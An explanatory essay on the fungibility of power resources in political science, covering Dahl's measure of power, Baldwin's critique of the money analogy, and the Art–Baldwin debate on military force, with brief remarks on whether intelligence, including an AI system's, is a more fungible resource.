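# Fungibility of power resources, and whether intelligence is more fungible than any other

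## What does it mean for a power resource to be fungible?

In political science, a power resource is anything one actor can use to get another to do what it would not otherwise do, such as money, troops, information, skill or a good name. A resource that is useful in one area of policy, such as defence, is fungible to the extent that it is also useful in others, such as trade or monetary affairs. Scholars of international relations have argued about fungibility since the 1960s, mostly over whether a state can use a strong army or a large economy for other purposes. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI imply that intelligence is more fungible than anything a government now owns, because they rest on the assumption that a high enough general ability would work on nearly any problem and against nearly any opponent.

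### Power as a relation

Older textbooks on international politics treated power as a possession. Analysts counted a state's population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, added them up somehow, and ranked the great powers by the total. David Baldwin's *Power and International Relations* describes how scholars in several disciplines came to see power instead as a relationship between actors after 1950. The most widely accepted definition of power is Robert Dahl's.

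Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, and nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic left or right at a junction where it normally goes straight on does have power over the drivers. What separates the two cases is what would have happened without the command, and Dahl builds his measure of power on that difference. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does nothing. The amount of A's power over B in this matter is

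M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his teacher does not change that chance, so M, the increase in probability, is zero. A threat to fail him in the course raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed at home, the father has what Dahl calls negative power.

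The teacher's right to fail Jones is a resource, which Dahl calls a base of power. It is "inert, passive" until the teacher uses it, here by making a threat, and the effect of the threat depends on the person threatened. In *Power analysis*, Stefano Guzzini (2010) retells a well-known case in which a sentry levels his gun at an intruder and orders him to halt, and the intruder does. If the intruder is himself a soldier, he may have stopped because soldiers obey sentries, not because of the gun. If he came wanting to be shot, the gun gives the sentry no hold over him, and arguably he is using the sentry. Judging the sentry's power therefore requires knowing what the intruder wants, as well as how the sentry is armed.

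The sociologist Steven Lukes and others later objected that power also works by keeping matters off the agenda or by shaping what people want. Baldwin replies in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the 1957 concept already covers such cases. He reports that Lukes now agrees but thinks the concept is too broad to guide research. The broad concept is useful here because it counts both persuasion and threats as power.

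### Scope, domain and weight

If power is a relation, then "A is powerful" is an incomplete claim. Baldwin lists several dimensions that complete it, three of which matter most here.

*Scope* is the part of B's behaviour that A can affect. Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, while the reverse may be true of North Korea. *Domain* is the set of actors A can influence; Russia's is smaller than the Soviet Union's was. (Dahl's 1957 article uses "domain" differently, for the base of power.) *Weight* is the probability that A succeeds. Other things equal, a country with a 90 per cent chance of getting what it wants in trade talks is more powerful in those talks than one with a 30 per cent chance. Baldwin also includes the costs to each side and the means A uses.

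Dahl could find no valid way to combine these into one number. In his example, he can get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. No one can say whether the professor or the police have more power without first deciding how an hour in an examination room compares with an hour of parking. Baldwin objects in the same way to ranking a golfer, a swimmer and a weightlifter by "athletic ability".

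An early test reported by Dahl suggests that influence in one scope does not usually come with influence in others, so the choice of scope matters in practice. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 United States senators by their apparent influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Of the eleven senators in the top group on foreign policy, three were also in the top group on taxes and four were in the bottom group, which is about what chance would produce. Senator Magnuson was at the top of one list and close to the bottom of the other.

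The rankings are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on recorded votes. A senator who guesses which way the majority will go and votes with it scores as well as one who led the majority to vote that way. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon and saw no practical way to solve it with the records available. The senators' rankings therefore illustrate well why claims about influence need to state their scope, but they are a poor measure of how far influence on one issue carries over to others.

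### A good hand, but for which game?

Claims about power resources, like claims about power itself, need to state their scope and domain. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who had once added up the elements of national power but later repudiated that method, argued that any estimate of a state's capabilities needs a *policy-contingency framework*, which states who is trying to get whom to do what, when, where and by what means.

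Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), uses the framework to explain why forecasts of power so often fail, as when a supposedly strong state loses to a weak one. He thinks the strong state more likely had the wrong resources for the contest ("he had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker") than used the right ones badly, which is the usual excuse. For example, the ability to deter an attack on one's homeland may be useless for winning over the population of a distant country.

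A power resource moved to a new setting may even work against its owner, rather than just lose some of its force. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would guarantee his own defeat. Possessing nuclear weapons also hinders a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. In both cases, M in Dahl's measure is negative.

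Guzzini grants that this careful approach stops analysts from explaining away any defeat by saying that the loser used its resources badly. But the analyst must now know the situation, the values of everyone involved and the skill of the actors before calling anything a power resource. The analysis therefore tends to shrink to particular cases and lose the overall picture of who governs. The analyst is also tempted to count every influence on B's behaviour as part of A's resources, until power seems to explain everything except luck.

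Baldwin's answer to the charge of narrowness is that a framework can be as broad as its purpose requires. The Sprouts conceded that covering every state in every contingency would involve millions of combinations, and proposed studying only those likely to matter. The simplest way to avoid building everything into the definition of a resource is to describe it first in terms that imply nothing about its effects, such as the number of ships or euros, and then ask what it achieves and where. Without that step, whether the resource transfers is hardly an empirical question.

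### Three senses of the word

Baldwin defines fungibility as how easily an actor can use a resource that works in one issue area in another. His standard example is money in a market economy. Guzzini starts from the older, commercial meaning, in which a good is fungible if another of the same kind can replace it without loss of value. He treats convertibility and mutual substitutability as forms of this. The two definitions overlap but differ, and separating three properties that the word covers clears up much of the confusion.

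- **Versatility**: the same resource works directly in many situations. A pocket knife opens parcels, cuts string and peels apples, and its owner need not exchange it for anything.
- **Convertibility**: the owner can trade the resource for other resources, or use it to produce them, at low loss. A piano that nobody in the house plays is no help with the rent, but a buyer may pay enough to cover three months of it.
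- **Interchangeability**: any unit will do in place of any other. One single-ride bus ticket is as good as the next.

A resource can be interchangeable, versatile or valuable in exchange without being all three. A bus ticket is perfectly interchangeable but has only one use, while a knife has many uses but would sell for very little. Money is unusual in having all three properties to a high degree, which is probably why people who reason from money to power tend not to notice which one they are relying on.

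Baldwin switches between convertibility and versatility. He is talking about convertibility when he remarks that the owner of an oil field can turn it into a factory with little trouble, while a state able to deter atomic attack cannot turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. A paragraph later he is talking about versatility, when he proposes to rank power resources by how likely they are to be effective "in most situations with regard to most people over the most scopes". He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom.

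Reputation and information, both in that top group, may deserve a high rank for versatility, but neither behaves like money in the other two respects. A reputation for keeping one's word helps in many negotiations, but its owner cannot sell it. Some information or other is useful in almost any situation, but the combination of a safe is no substitute for the date of an invasion. Interchangeability matters in particular because, as Guzzini explains, an analyst can combine different kinds of resources into a single index of national power only if one kind can stand in for another without losing much of its value. Theories of the balance of power need something like that index, and versatility alone does not make it possible.

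None of the three properties depends on how much of a resource an actor has. Some scholars hold that power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones, because strong states can do more things with what they have. Baldwin objects that this confuses how much a state has with what a given amount can do. A rich person can buy more than a poor person, but their dollars are equally fungible.

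### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose a government can use either an aircraft carrier with its escorts or a large sum of cash. The table gives invented probabilities that each resource, used alone, gets the target to comply in four situations. For simplicity, assume the target would certainly not comply if neither were used, so each entry is also Dahl's M.

| Situation (invented) | Carrier group | Cash |
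|---|---|---|
| Get a hostile neighbour to call off a seaborne invasion | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Get a foreign government to sign a trade agreement | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Get a small state to change its vote at the United Nations | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Get a foreign laboratory to share an unpublished vaccine design | 0.0 | 0.4 |

If all four situations count equally, cash is the greater power resource, with an average score of 0.475 against 0.30 for the carrier group. But an island state that fears invasion most might give the first situation, invasion, a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The carrier group then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.0) = 0.66, and cash scores 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.37. The ranking reverses even though what each resource can do has not changed. If the other three situations share the remaining weight equally, the two resources score the same when invasion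 carries about 42 per cent of the total weight.

So power has no total until someone chooses which situations to count and how much weight to give each. Choosing the rows is itself a kind of weighting. Replacing the vaccine with a second naval crisis, for example, would raise the carrier group's average even though the group had gained no ships. An analyst who ranks states by their ability to win wars has in effect put nearly all the weight on the first row.

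Cash looks more versatile than the carrier group here whatever the weighting, in the sense that it never scores very badly. Its scores range from 0.3 to 0.6, while the carrier group's range from 0.0 to 0.9. But consistent scores are not enough for a high rank, since a resource that scored 0.05 everywhere would be more consistent than cash and nearly useless. When Baldwin ranks resources, he has in mind scores that are both high and consistent.

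The table also leaves out convertibility, because it counts only direct use. If the government had ten years' warning and could hire shipyards and sailors, it could spend its cash on a fleet, and the 0.3 in the first row would rise. A week's warning would be too short for this, which is one reason the Sprouts were right to include time in the framework.

A third column in such a table could represent intelligence, in the form of a very able person or AI system. Like the other two columns, it would need to specify how much ability there is, on whose behalf and against whom it is used, how much time there is, and what other resources are available. Its entries might be high in every row because reasoning helps directly with invasions, treaties, votes and vaccines. Or they might be modest at first and rise only as the person or system used that ability to acquire money, allies and equipment.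 The first case would be versatility and the second convertibility, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

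## Why is money the standard case, and does politics have an equivalent?

Money is the usual example of a fungible resource because someone with enough of it can quickly buy almost anything on sale from almost any seller. Several social scientists have hoped to find an equivalent in politics. The political theorist George Catlin argued in 1927 that the study of politics could not become a science without a unit of value, which economics already had in money. In the 1960s the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed that power itself works like money in politics.

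### Power as a currency

*The Meanings of Money* (Carruthers, 2010) lists the three main functions that textbooks give money. Money is a medium of exchange, which people accept because they can pass it on; a measure of value, in which they state prices; and a store of value, which they can keep until they need it. Parsons claimed that power performs the first two functions in politics. He also identified four "symbolic media" by which people secure compliance (money, power, influence and commitment to values), though Scott (2020), a sociologist who has tried to build on the scheme, calls it incomplete and inconsistent.

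Deutsch started his explanation with political barter, in which a group of households supports a ruler in return for one particular decision. In a more developed system, the population gives its government general loyalty, and the government takes general responsibility, including for decisions that prove unpopular. Deutsch called power the currency that makes this wider exchange easy, much as money lets a baker buy shoes from a shoemaker who wants no bread.

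Parsons also compared politicians to bankers. Followers "deposit" their support with a leader, who can use some of it for purposes the followers never specified, so the total amount of power in the society grows. Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), thought this was perhaps the most provocative part of the analogy and worked through the banking side. If banks must hold 20 per cent of their deposits in reserve, a first deposit of $10 million can grow to 10 ÷ 0.2 = $50 million in deposits, with $40 million out on loan, provided the borrowers' money always goes back into a bank. No bank could then repay all its depositors at once. A government that has relied on general support to make many promises is in much the same position, and a loss of confidence can ruin a bank or a government.

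Coleman (1970), in *Political Money*, compared power with money to look for political reforms. He observed that economies had moved from barter to bank deposits and credit, while democracies still relied on institutions whose forms went back to Greece and Rome. He wanted to know which differences between power and money were intrinsic and which might be removed by new institutions. One of his historical cases suggests that money can arise from ordinary promises. Lancashire manufacturers in the early industrial period paid one another with bills of exchange, which were debts owed by other manufacturers. Each holder guaranteed the bill by endorsing it and passed it on, and local businesses accepted these bills more freely than Bank of England notes.

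The early critics mostly thought Parsons had left out coercion. *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (Chazel, 1964) argued that power rests on command of force and exists before any law recognises it. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (Giddens, 1968) argued that Parsons was at least as partisan as the coercion theorists he wanted to replace. Both objections concern what power rests on, whereas Baldwin's would hold even in a society where nobody used force.

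### What a buyer has

If power is a relation between two actors, as Dahl defines it, then comparing power with money is comparing an effect with one of the means of producing it. Baldwin thinks the proper economic counterpart of political power is *purchasing power*, a relation in which A gets B to sell something B would otherwise have kept. Robinson Crusoe may have saved coins from the wreck, but he had no purchasing power until Friday arrived.

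*Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin, 1978) gives the example of a customer who wants a loaf of bread. He could threaten the seller with a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars or pay the marked price. Any of these might get him the bread, though paying the marked price probably has the fewest drawbacks. Money is therefore one of several resources behind purchasing power. A buyer can sometimes do almost as well with an honest face, a personal acquaintance with the seller or something to barter. Money also does not guarantee a sale, and people seldom notice its limits at home. It is limited in scope, since most people cannot buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship at any price, and in domain, since an American quarter will not work in a French vending machine.

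Baldwin defines money as a power resource that will very probably let its owner exercise purchasing power of general scope (what it can buy) and domain (from whom). Probability, scope and domain can each vary, so "moneyness" is a matter of degree. A bookshop's gift card is almost certain to work, but only for books and only in that shop. A dollar bill does well on all three measures in the United States and less well abroad. Elsewhere Baldwin adds speed, arguing that money differs from other assets because it buys a greater variety of things from more people more quickly.

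On this definition, politics has an equivalent of money if some political resource works with high probability on many kinds of behaviour and on many people. Whether any resource does is an empirical question.

### Exchange, measurement and saving

The loyalty that Deutsch described is not a medium of exchange. Baldwin points out that swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is still barter, however vague the contents. An exchange becomes monetary when people accept a thing because they can trade it again later. A government that receives loyalty gets the support itself, not a token it can spend elsewhere.

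Baldwin suggests that the nearest political counterpart to money is symbols of legitimate power, such as titles, badges, uniforms and votes. When the townspeople in a western pin a sheriff's badge on John Wayne, they give him something he can use to command others. A police uniform works for an impostor too, at least for a while. These symbols can even lose value through inflation, since real policemen would have trouble if everybody dressed like them. But a badge works only for certain orders in a certain place, and the sheriff cannot use it to pay for something in the next town.

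Votes come closer, because a voter could in principle sell one. Political scientists and economists have proposed allowing this. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* explains that people who care more about a decision would buy more votes, compensating the others for giving up their say. The paper also reports the standard objection that vote trading harms third parties. If one member of a three-person committee sells her vote to the second, the third may lose a decision he would have won, without being paid. Even a free market in votes would not create a general political currency, because a vote on a city council is useless in a parliament.

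Some of this narrowness may be deliberate. Baldwin observes that membership of the ruling party in a totalitarian state brings power in homes, at parties, in shops and on the street, whereas a constitutional government confines each office to its own business. He reads Coleman as treating the lack of a political equivalent of money as a defect, but suggests that people might not want one. If he is right, power is less fungible than money at least partly because people have kept it that way, since fungible political resources would be dangerous.

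The analogy between power and money is weaker when it comes to measuring value. Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 goods and no money. Each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good, which makes about 125 billion exchange rates. If people agree to state every price in one good, such as gold or rice, they need only 499,999. He argues that this agreement has to come before a medium of exchange can develop, because nobody can sensibly accept a thing for later trade without some idea of what others will give for it. Deutsch conceded that power could be quantified only imperfectly, but treated this as a minor shortcoming. For Baldwin, measuring political power is like measuring purchasing power in an economy without money.

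Soldiers, tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs and gold coins, but there is no agreement in politics on how many votes a tank is worth. Parsons and Deutsch compared force behind power to gold behind paper money, which seemed to make force a natural unit. But by the time Baldwin wrote, Americans could not legally pay debts in gold, and most economists thought it was wrong to believe that gold determines the value of money. Gold is valuable because people want it, and how much force can achieve also depends on people's attitudes, which vary between societies and periods.

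Some political resources last for years, as money does, including weapons and sometimes a reputation. Others cannot usefully be saved. Coleman notes that the powers of an office belong to the office, not to the person in it. An official's threat to resign is a personal resource, but he can use it a few times at most. Even a resource that lasts may be useless in a particular emergency.

### The wrong reserve

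A household that saves for a financial disaster is also ready for a small setback. The same dollars can pay the chemist, the bank or the tax office, so apart from tax problems it is hard to imagine having too many of them. In a 1979 article, Baldwin uses this point to attack worst-case planning, in which a government prepares for the worst a rival could do and gives little thought to what the rival intends.

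The argument for worst-case planning resembles the argument for saving money, but it holds only if the resources that meet the worst threat also meet lesser ones. Baldwin gives cases in which they make matters worse. Preparing to strike first with nuclear weapons may weaken deterrence, presumably because a rival that fears such a strike has more reason to attack early. A country that stores enough grain for a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food. Preparing for complete economic self-sufficiency may weaken a country's bargaining position in trade talks. These cases show that preparing for the worst can do harm beyond the money spent, which a planner who thinks of power as a bank balance will overlook. They do not show that it is usually a mistake, because Baldwin does not estimate how often such harm occurs.

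The same lack of a common unit undermines attempts to add up a country's power. A firm can total its inventory because every item has a price, even if the inventory consists of horses and pigs. Ray Cline, who had been Deputy Director for Intelligence at the CIA, tried to do something similar for forty countries in *World Power Assessment* (1975), with the formula

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Here P is perceived power, C is population and territory, E is economic capability, M is military capability, S is strategic purpose and W is the will to pursue a national strategy. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5.

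Much of that gap comes from Cline's judgement of strategy, S, which he scored at 0.8 for the Soviet Union and 0.3 for the United States. Because S multiplies the whole first bracket, raising the American figure to 0.8 would have added half of the country's combined score for people, land, economy and armed forces. Cline gave high marks to states with clear plans for expansion. Baldwin objects that the formula takes almost no account of whom a state is trying to influence or in what. The formula produces a single figure, as a price does, but no one has ever traded at that figure. Scholars still use composite measures of this kind. *Reconsidering Power in International Relations* uses an index of national capabilities to compare 20 countries between 1991 and 2012, although it adds measures of diplomatic representation and war proneness to capture some of the relations between states.

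### Where money stops working

Baldwin's rough ranking of power resources puts information, a cognitive resource, near the top with money, and no weapon ranks that high. The ranking is an informed guess, and he expected others to disagree with parts of it.

He adds that no political power resource begins to approach the fungibility of money. Since money is on his list, this makes sense only if money can buy less in politics than in a market. There is good reason to think so, because every society bars people from buying certain things. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), called these bans *blocked exchanges* and included the sale of votes among them. The rich can often buy political influence in other ways, but the ban at least makes them do it less directly.

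Custom also blocks exchanges. In Carruthers's example, a dinner guest in the United States may bring the hosts a bottle of wine but would insult them by giving them its price in cash. People also resist the comparisons that money makes easy. The fund for victims of the September 11, 2001 attacks paid families an average of $2.1 million and a minimum of $250,000, and many relatives were angry at the suggestion that one life was worth eight times another.

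Even where spending is allowed, people make money less fungible by *earmarking* it, or treating some of it as different from the rest. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that American households between 1870 and 1930 treated money differently depending on whether the husband or the wife had brought it in, whether it was regular income or a windfall, and whether it came from work or charity. Carruthers shows that organisations earmark money too. Budgets typically forbid departments to move funds between headings during the year, and lenders set conditions on how borrowers may use loans. A government with a very large budget may therefore have little cash available for a particular dispute. Carruthers adds that the ability to impose such limits depends on power, so money's fungibility partly results from the political struggles that money is supposed to help win.

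A currency also needs a working state, or some other source of trust. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian government could not enforce a single currency throughout the country. Regional means of payment and elaborate barter systems appeared, and in some places people used vodka and moonshine as money.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The French sociologist Raymond Aron made the best-known objection to the analogy in 1962. He was challenging realists, who explain international politics mainly by competition between states for power and security, and who often assume that states maximise power as people in economic theory maximise utility. As Guzzini explains the objection, Aron accepted that economists could combine a person's conflicting aims into a single scale of utility, because people in a money economy already compare and trade off their aims in prices. Statesmen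 have no such prices, so a theorist who puts security, prestige and wealth on one scale of power has to make up that scale.

Realists answer that diplomats have often measured power when drawing up settlements or judging whether two alliances were evenly matched. On this view, power and money differ only in degree. The realist Robert Art adds that it would be absurd to deny that leaders sometimes have a rough sense of one another's capabilities.

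Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, replies that diplomats must agree on what counts as power before they can measure it. Their measure is a convention, and any state that does badly by it can dispute it. Guzzini discusses a 1969 lecture in which the political scientist Daniel Frei claimed that peace would no longer be a problem if states agreed on a measure of power, because they wouldn't need to fight to find out who was stronger. If Frei was even partly right, some wars are evidence that this agreement tends to fail when the stakes are high.

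But the measure being a convention cannot be the whole answer, because money is a convention too. The Lancashire bills were worth something only because manufacturers trusted one another to honour them. The realists are probably right that the difference is one of degree, as Baldwin's notion of moneyness implies, but it is a very large difference. A shopkeeper and a customer can discuss the price of bread without first negotiating what a dollar is. Even when diplomats agree that one navy is stronger than another, they still have no rate at which ships exchange for votes on a trade treaty.

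## Does military force transfer to other issues?

Warships may help a government in a trade dispute even if nobody can measure their value in votes. Baldwin and Art disagreed for years about how far this help extends. Baldwin thought military resources had narrow uses, which scholars habitually exaggerated, while Art thought force affected a great power's relations well beyond war.

### The paradox of unrealized power

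By the 1970s, forecasts based on military strength had failed so often that Baldwin called the pattern the "paradox of unrealized power". The United States could not win in Vietnam. The historian Arthur Schlesinger wrote that President Johnson found it inconceivable that the greatest power in the world could fail to dispose of some "night-riders in black pajamas". In January 1968 North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an American naval intelligence ship, and held its crew for eleven months. Planes loaded with nuclear bombs might deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing a ship at short notice. In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war, despite American military superiority.

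When a strong state fails to get its way, one explanation is that it had the power but failed to convert it into results, through bad luck, incompetence or a lack of nerve. On this view, the Arabs had tanks but didn't know how to use them, or the Americans had the bombs but lacked the will. The other explanation is low fungibility, meaning that resources useful on one issue may be of little use on another, just as a good bridge hand may be a poor one in poker.

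Baldwin prefers the second explanation, partly because analysts can explain away any failed forecast by blaming a lack of skill or will. An analyst who counted two-headed goats and asses' jawbones as sources of strength could blame poor leadership if a country with many of both lost a third world war. Baldwin thinks people reason in much the same way when they blame Vietnam on spineless leaders because they cannot see how else a country with so many soldiers and nuclear weapons could have failed. He accepts that skill and will matter, but he wants analysts to include the chance of poor execution or weak commitment in their original estimate, so that a defeat counts against the estimate.

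His other reason is that talk of conversion draws attention to the person using the resource and away from the target. If A threatens to beat B, and B is a masochist, the threat cannot work, but an analyst who thinks in terms of conversion will probably conclude that A made it clumsily. Baldwin makes a similar objection to the political economist Klaus Knorr, who distinguished the "putative" power that a state holds from the power it actually exercises. Knorr considered the target's perceptions and values only to explain how putative power becomes actual power. Baldwin would consider them from the start, as in the case of the sentry and the intruder.

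The low-fungibility explanation can also excuse a failed forecast, since an analyst can say after any defeat that the loser's forces were wrong for that contest. Baldwin's preference for this explanation is therefore convincing only when analysts specify the type of contest in advance. The two explanations do, however, make different predictions. Better leaders with the same forces should succeed at the same task if poor leadership was the problem, but fail if the forces were of the wrong kind. Vietnam was a rough test of this. American presidents, commanders and methods changed during the war without changing the result, but the later leaders inherited a war that much of the public had turned against.

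Baldwin treats the skill of the person making the threat as a resource like any other. This matters for claims about intelligence because political skill is largely cognitive. The example of the masochist suggests that skill comes in at least two kinds. Skill in making threats is useless against him, but skill in judging people could help A notice what B enjoys and offer him money instead. An actor who chooses well among his resources is therefore less limited by the narrowness of each one, provided that one of them would work. American commanders in 1968 presumably understood that a rescue called for conventional bombs, but their planes had none loaded.

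### Where the burden of proof lies

Baldwin treated fungibility as a question of which working assumption would be most useful to students of international politics over the next decade, rather than one with a yes-or-no answer. He proposed that they start by assuming that a resource works only in particular situations, and relax the assumption as they found evidence of transfer. He cited the Vietnam War, the oil embargo and the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who had shown that a slight change in circumstances can turn an asset into a liability. He also argued that scholars often exaggerated fungibility but hardly ever exaggerated the importance of context. His proposal was thus partly a correction to the habits of his field in 1979, and a field that tended to underestimate fungibility might do better to start by assuming that resources transfer.

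The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye also doubted that power was very fungible. Their *Power and Interdependence* (1977) criticised the traditional emphasis on force and pointed to its rising costs, at a time when, as The National Interest's *Globalization and American Power* describes, people had again begun to associate economic interdependence with peace. Yet Keohane and Nye started from theories that assume power is fungible, and tried to understand the exceptions. An analyst who follows them will presume that the state with the strongest forces also gets its way over, say, fishing rights, until there is evidence that it doesn't, while one who follows Baldwin will want evidence that it does.

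Keohane and Nye also held that force "dominates" other means of power. They argued that economic measures alone will probably fail against a serious use of military force, and that the state with superior force will prevail if nothing constrains the choice of instruments. Baldwin replied that this should be tested rather than assumed. It was not obvious to him that American threats of force had worked better in 1973 than the Arab embargo. Keohane and Nye thought that Soviet military power helped the Soviet Union to dominate Eastern Europe economically as well as politically. Baldwin suspected that the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia had caused lasting resentment and so hindered Soviet domination in some respects. He did not press this point far, because the failure of an argument for a claim adds little support to the opposite claim.

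Baldwin also objects more generally to assuming that an advantage in the last resort gives a country power in other situations. Keohane and Nye distinguished two ways in which one country can depend on another. *Sensitivity* is how much a country suffers from outside events under its present policies, and *vulnerability* is how much it would still suffer after changing them. They expected vulnerability to matter more as a source of power. Baldwin answers that a husband may be physically stronger than his wife and better able to survive a divorce, but these advantages may matter little if both are strongly committed to staying married and settling their quarrels without violence.

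When allies are committed to an alliance or a trading system, the one with the larger army may gain little from it in an argument over tariffs. Guzzini likewise doubts that the United States can use its military resources against friends as it can against enemies. Still, an unspoken threat can affect a dispute. The size of the effect presumably depends on how sure the weaker partner is that the stronger one would never carry out the threat.

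Force may not even transfer well from one kind of war to another. Baldwin argues that nuclear, conventional, limited and guerrilla wars differ so widely that it might be better to speak of several kinds of military power. If he is right, a government that wants to "maximise its military might" has to choose which kind, and building more of one can leave it with less of another.

### Spillover and linkage

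Art (1996), by contrast, argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* that force affects issues beyond war in two ways. The first is *spillover*, in which military security shapes other relations, such as trade between the countries that enjoy it. The second is *linkage*, in which a state uses its protection of another state to win concessions on other issues.

*Evaluating the Fungibility of Information Power* (2012), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, summarises Art's argument as a claim that force has ripple effects on other issues. It gives the example of the Persian Gulf, where the United States has benefited economically from its ability to provide protection. Its arrangement with Saudi Arabia is essentially to protect the regime physically in return for economic benefits. This arrangement partly explains how a single family has kept control of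 a country where observers have repeatedly predicted a revolution. The essay also cites the political scientist Barry Posen, who argues that American strategy rests on military control of the air and sea routes that commerce uses.

Safe sea routes are a case of spillover, and they benefit every country that buys oil from the Gulf, including America's rivals. Whether they give the United States power over anyone depends partly on the definition of power. Max Weber defined it as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance, so an unintended side effect would not count. But Baldwin points out that a causal definition need not include intentions. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to manage the American economy, it also affects other countries, and he has no doubt that such effects are real and important. Even under a causal definition, a state has little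 to bargain with if it cannot close a sea route to one buyer without closing it to all. Spillover is good evidence that force is valuable outside war, but weaker evidence that a state can use it to get particular things.

Linkage is more clearly a use of power, because the protector asks for something. It is a form of convertibility that works by barter. How much the protector can ask for should depend on the other side's alternatives. Baldwin defines dependence by how much a party would lose without a relationship, and remarks that a smoker who can quit at will is not an addict. So a threatened government with no other potential protector should concede a good deal, while one with a strong army or another offer of protection should concede little.

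A protector can also depend on the state it protects. Saudi Arabia joined the 1973 oil embargo even though it already relied on the United States for military support. American protection did not secure the oil when Americans most wanted it, though it may have brought other benefits and perhaps shortened the embargo.

Guzzini thinks any general theory of linkage is bound to fail. Such a theory would need a common measure for moving from one issue area to another, and issue areas are separate because no such measure exists. This is a good argument against fixed exchange rates between army divisions and tariffs. But it doesn't rule out particular bargains, since two farmers can swap a pig for a plough without knowing what either would sell for elsewhere. Art's case requires only that enough bargains of this kind can be made on good enough terms.

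Scholars have trouble identifying these bargains because governments often leave the terms vague. Baldwin observes that even a donor who asked for nothing may later remind the recipient that he owes a favour. If a protected ally lowers a tariff, one scholar can say it did so in return for protection, and another can say it would have done so anyway. Settling the disagreement would require Dahl's p₂, here the probability that the ally would have lowered the tariff without the protection, which no record contains.

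To judge whether force converts easily into concessions, we have to compare their value with the cost of the protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a fleet in a region costs 100 a year and brings in concessions worth 30. A government that sent the fleet only to obtain the concessions loses 70 a year, but one that needed the fleet there for its own defence gets the concessions at almost no extra cost. Linkage therefore looks much more worthwhile when a state already has the forces than when it would have to buy more.

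CNAS also distinguishes the influence of force in the background from its effect when a state uses it. Forces stationed in a region can shape how countries there deal with one another, but using force is very costly and its political results are unreliable. Even a successful invasion does not guarantee that the defeated country will adopt the kind of government the invader wants.

The CNAS essay concludes that information is much harder than force to link to other issues, but Baldwin ranks information among the most fungible resources. The two judgements are compatible, because Baldwin is considering how many situations a resource is useful in, whereas the essay addresses whether one government can tie it to a different issue. Information is probably harder to link than force because a protector can renew or withdraw its protection for decades, while a secret loses most of its bargaining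 value once the other side knows it.

CNAS adds that covert action and deception depend heavily on what other resources are available. The covert operation that overthrew Iran's prime minister in 1953 was possible only because powerful groups inside the country were receptive to it. Soviet deception helped destroy the German armies in Belorussia in 1944, but a much larger Soviet force did the fighting. These examples are selected, with no count of successes and failures, so they show that information sometimes needs other resources, but not how often.

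### Is force more fungible for strong states?

Art and Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist, are among the scholars who think power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones. Baldwin answers them with his comparison of rich and poor people's dollars. He concludes that their claim rests either on a confused concept of fungibility or on reasoning that nobody has yet stated.

Baldwin replied to Art in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art responded in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). The exchange did not settle the matter, since Baldwin still gave this verdict in a later survey of the field. Guzzini, who largely shares Baldwin's view of power, wrote in 2009 that realists who played down the problem of fungibility had never really answered Baldwin's criticisms or Aron's.

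At least one argument would support Art and Waltz. Suppose a state needs 100 warships to defend its coast. If it has 150, it can offer 50 of them to a threatened neighbour in return for a trade agreement. A second state with a similar coast but only 50 ships needs them all at home and cannot offer any. This compares two equal sets of 50 ships, as Baldwin requires, yet the 50 ships have more uses as part of the larger fleet. The amount a state holds therefore does seem to matter.

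Baldwin could reply that a poor person's dollars are also committed, to rent and food, and nobody calls them less fungible for that reason. On this view, the first state just has more to spare. But a dollar buys roughly a dollar's worth of bread whoever spends it, whereas a single warship may deter nobody until it joins a fleet of a certain size. Where a resource has such thresholds, a larger stock can have uses that a smaller one lacks. How common these thresholds are is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between resources.

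Having more military force can also limit what a country can do with it. Baldwin notes that weapons that deter one country may start an arms race with another. Guzzini adds that persistently using a resource can reduce its value, and that police are most powerful when they never need to shoot because people accept their authority.

Strong states may also appear to have fungible power only because they are strong in several ways at once. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States was the world's only great power because it had a decisive lead in all the components of power, which he listed as economic, military, technological and geopolitical. The sociologist Michael Mann, whom Guzzini cites, denied that the economic lead was clear and considered American political and ideological power inadequate. A state with such a lead could win disputes over many issues without transferring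 power from one issue to another, by using money in one dispute and ships in the next.

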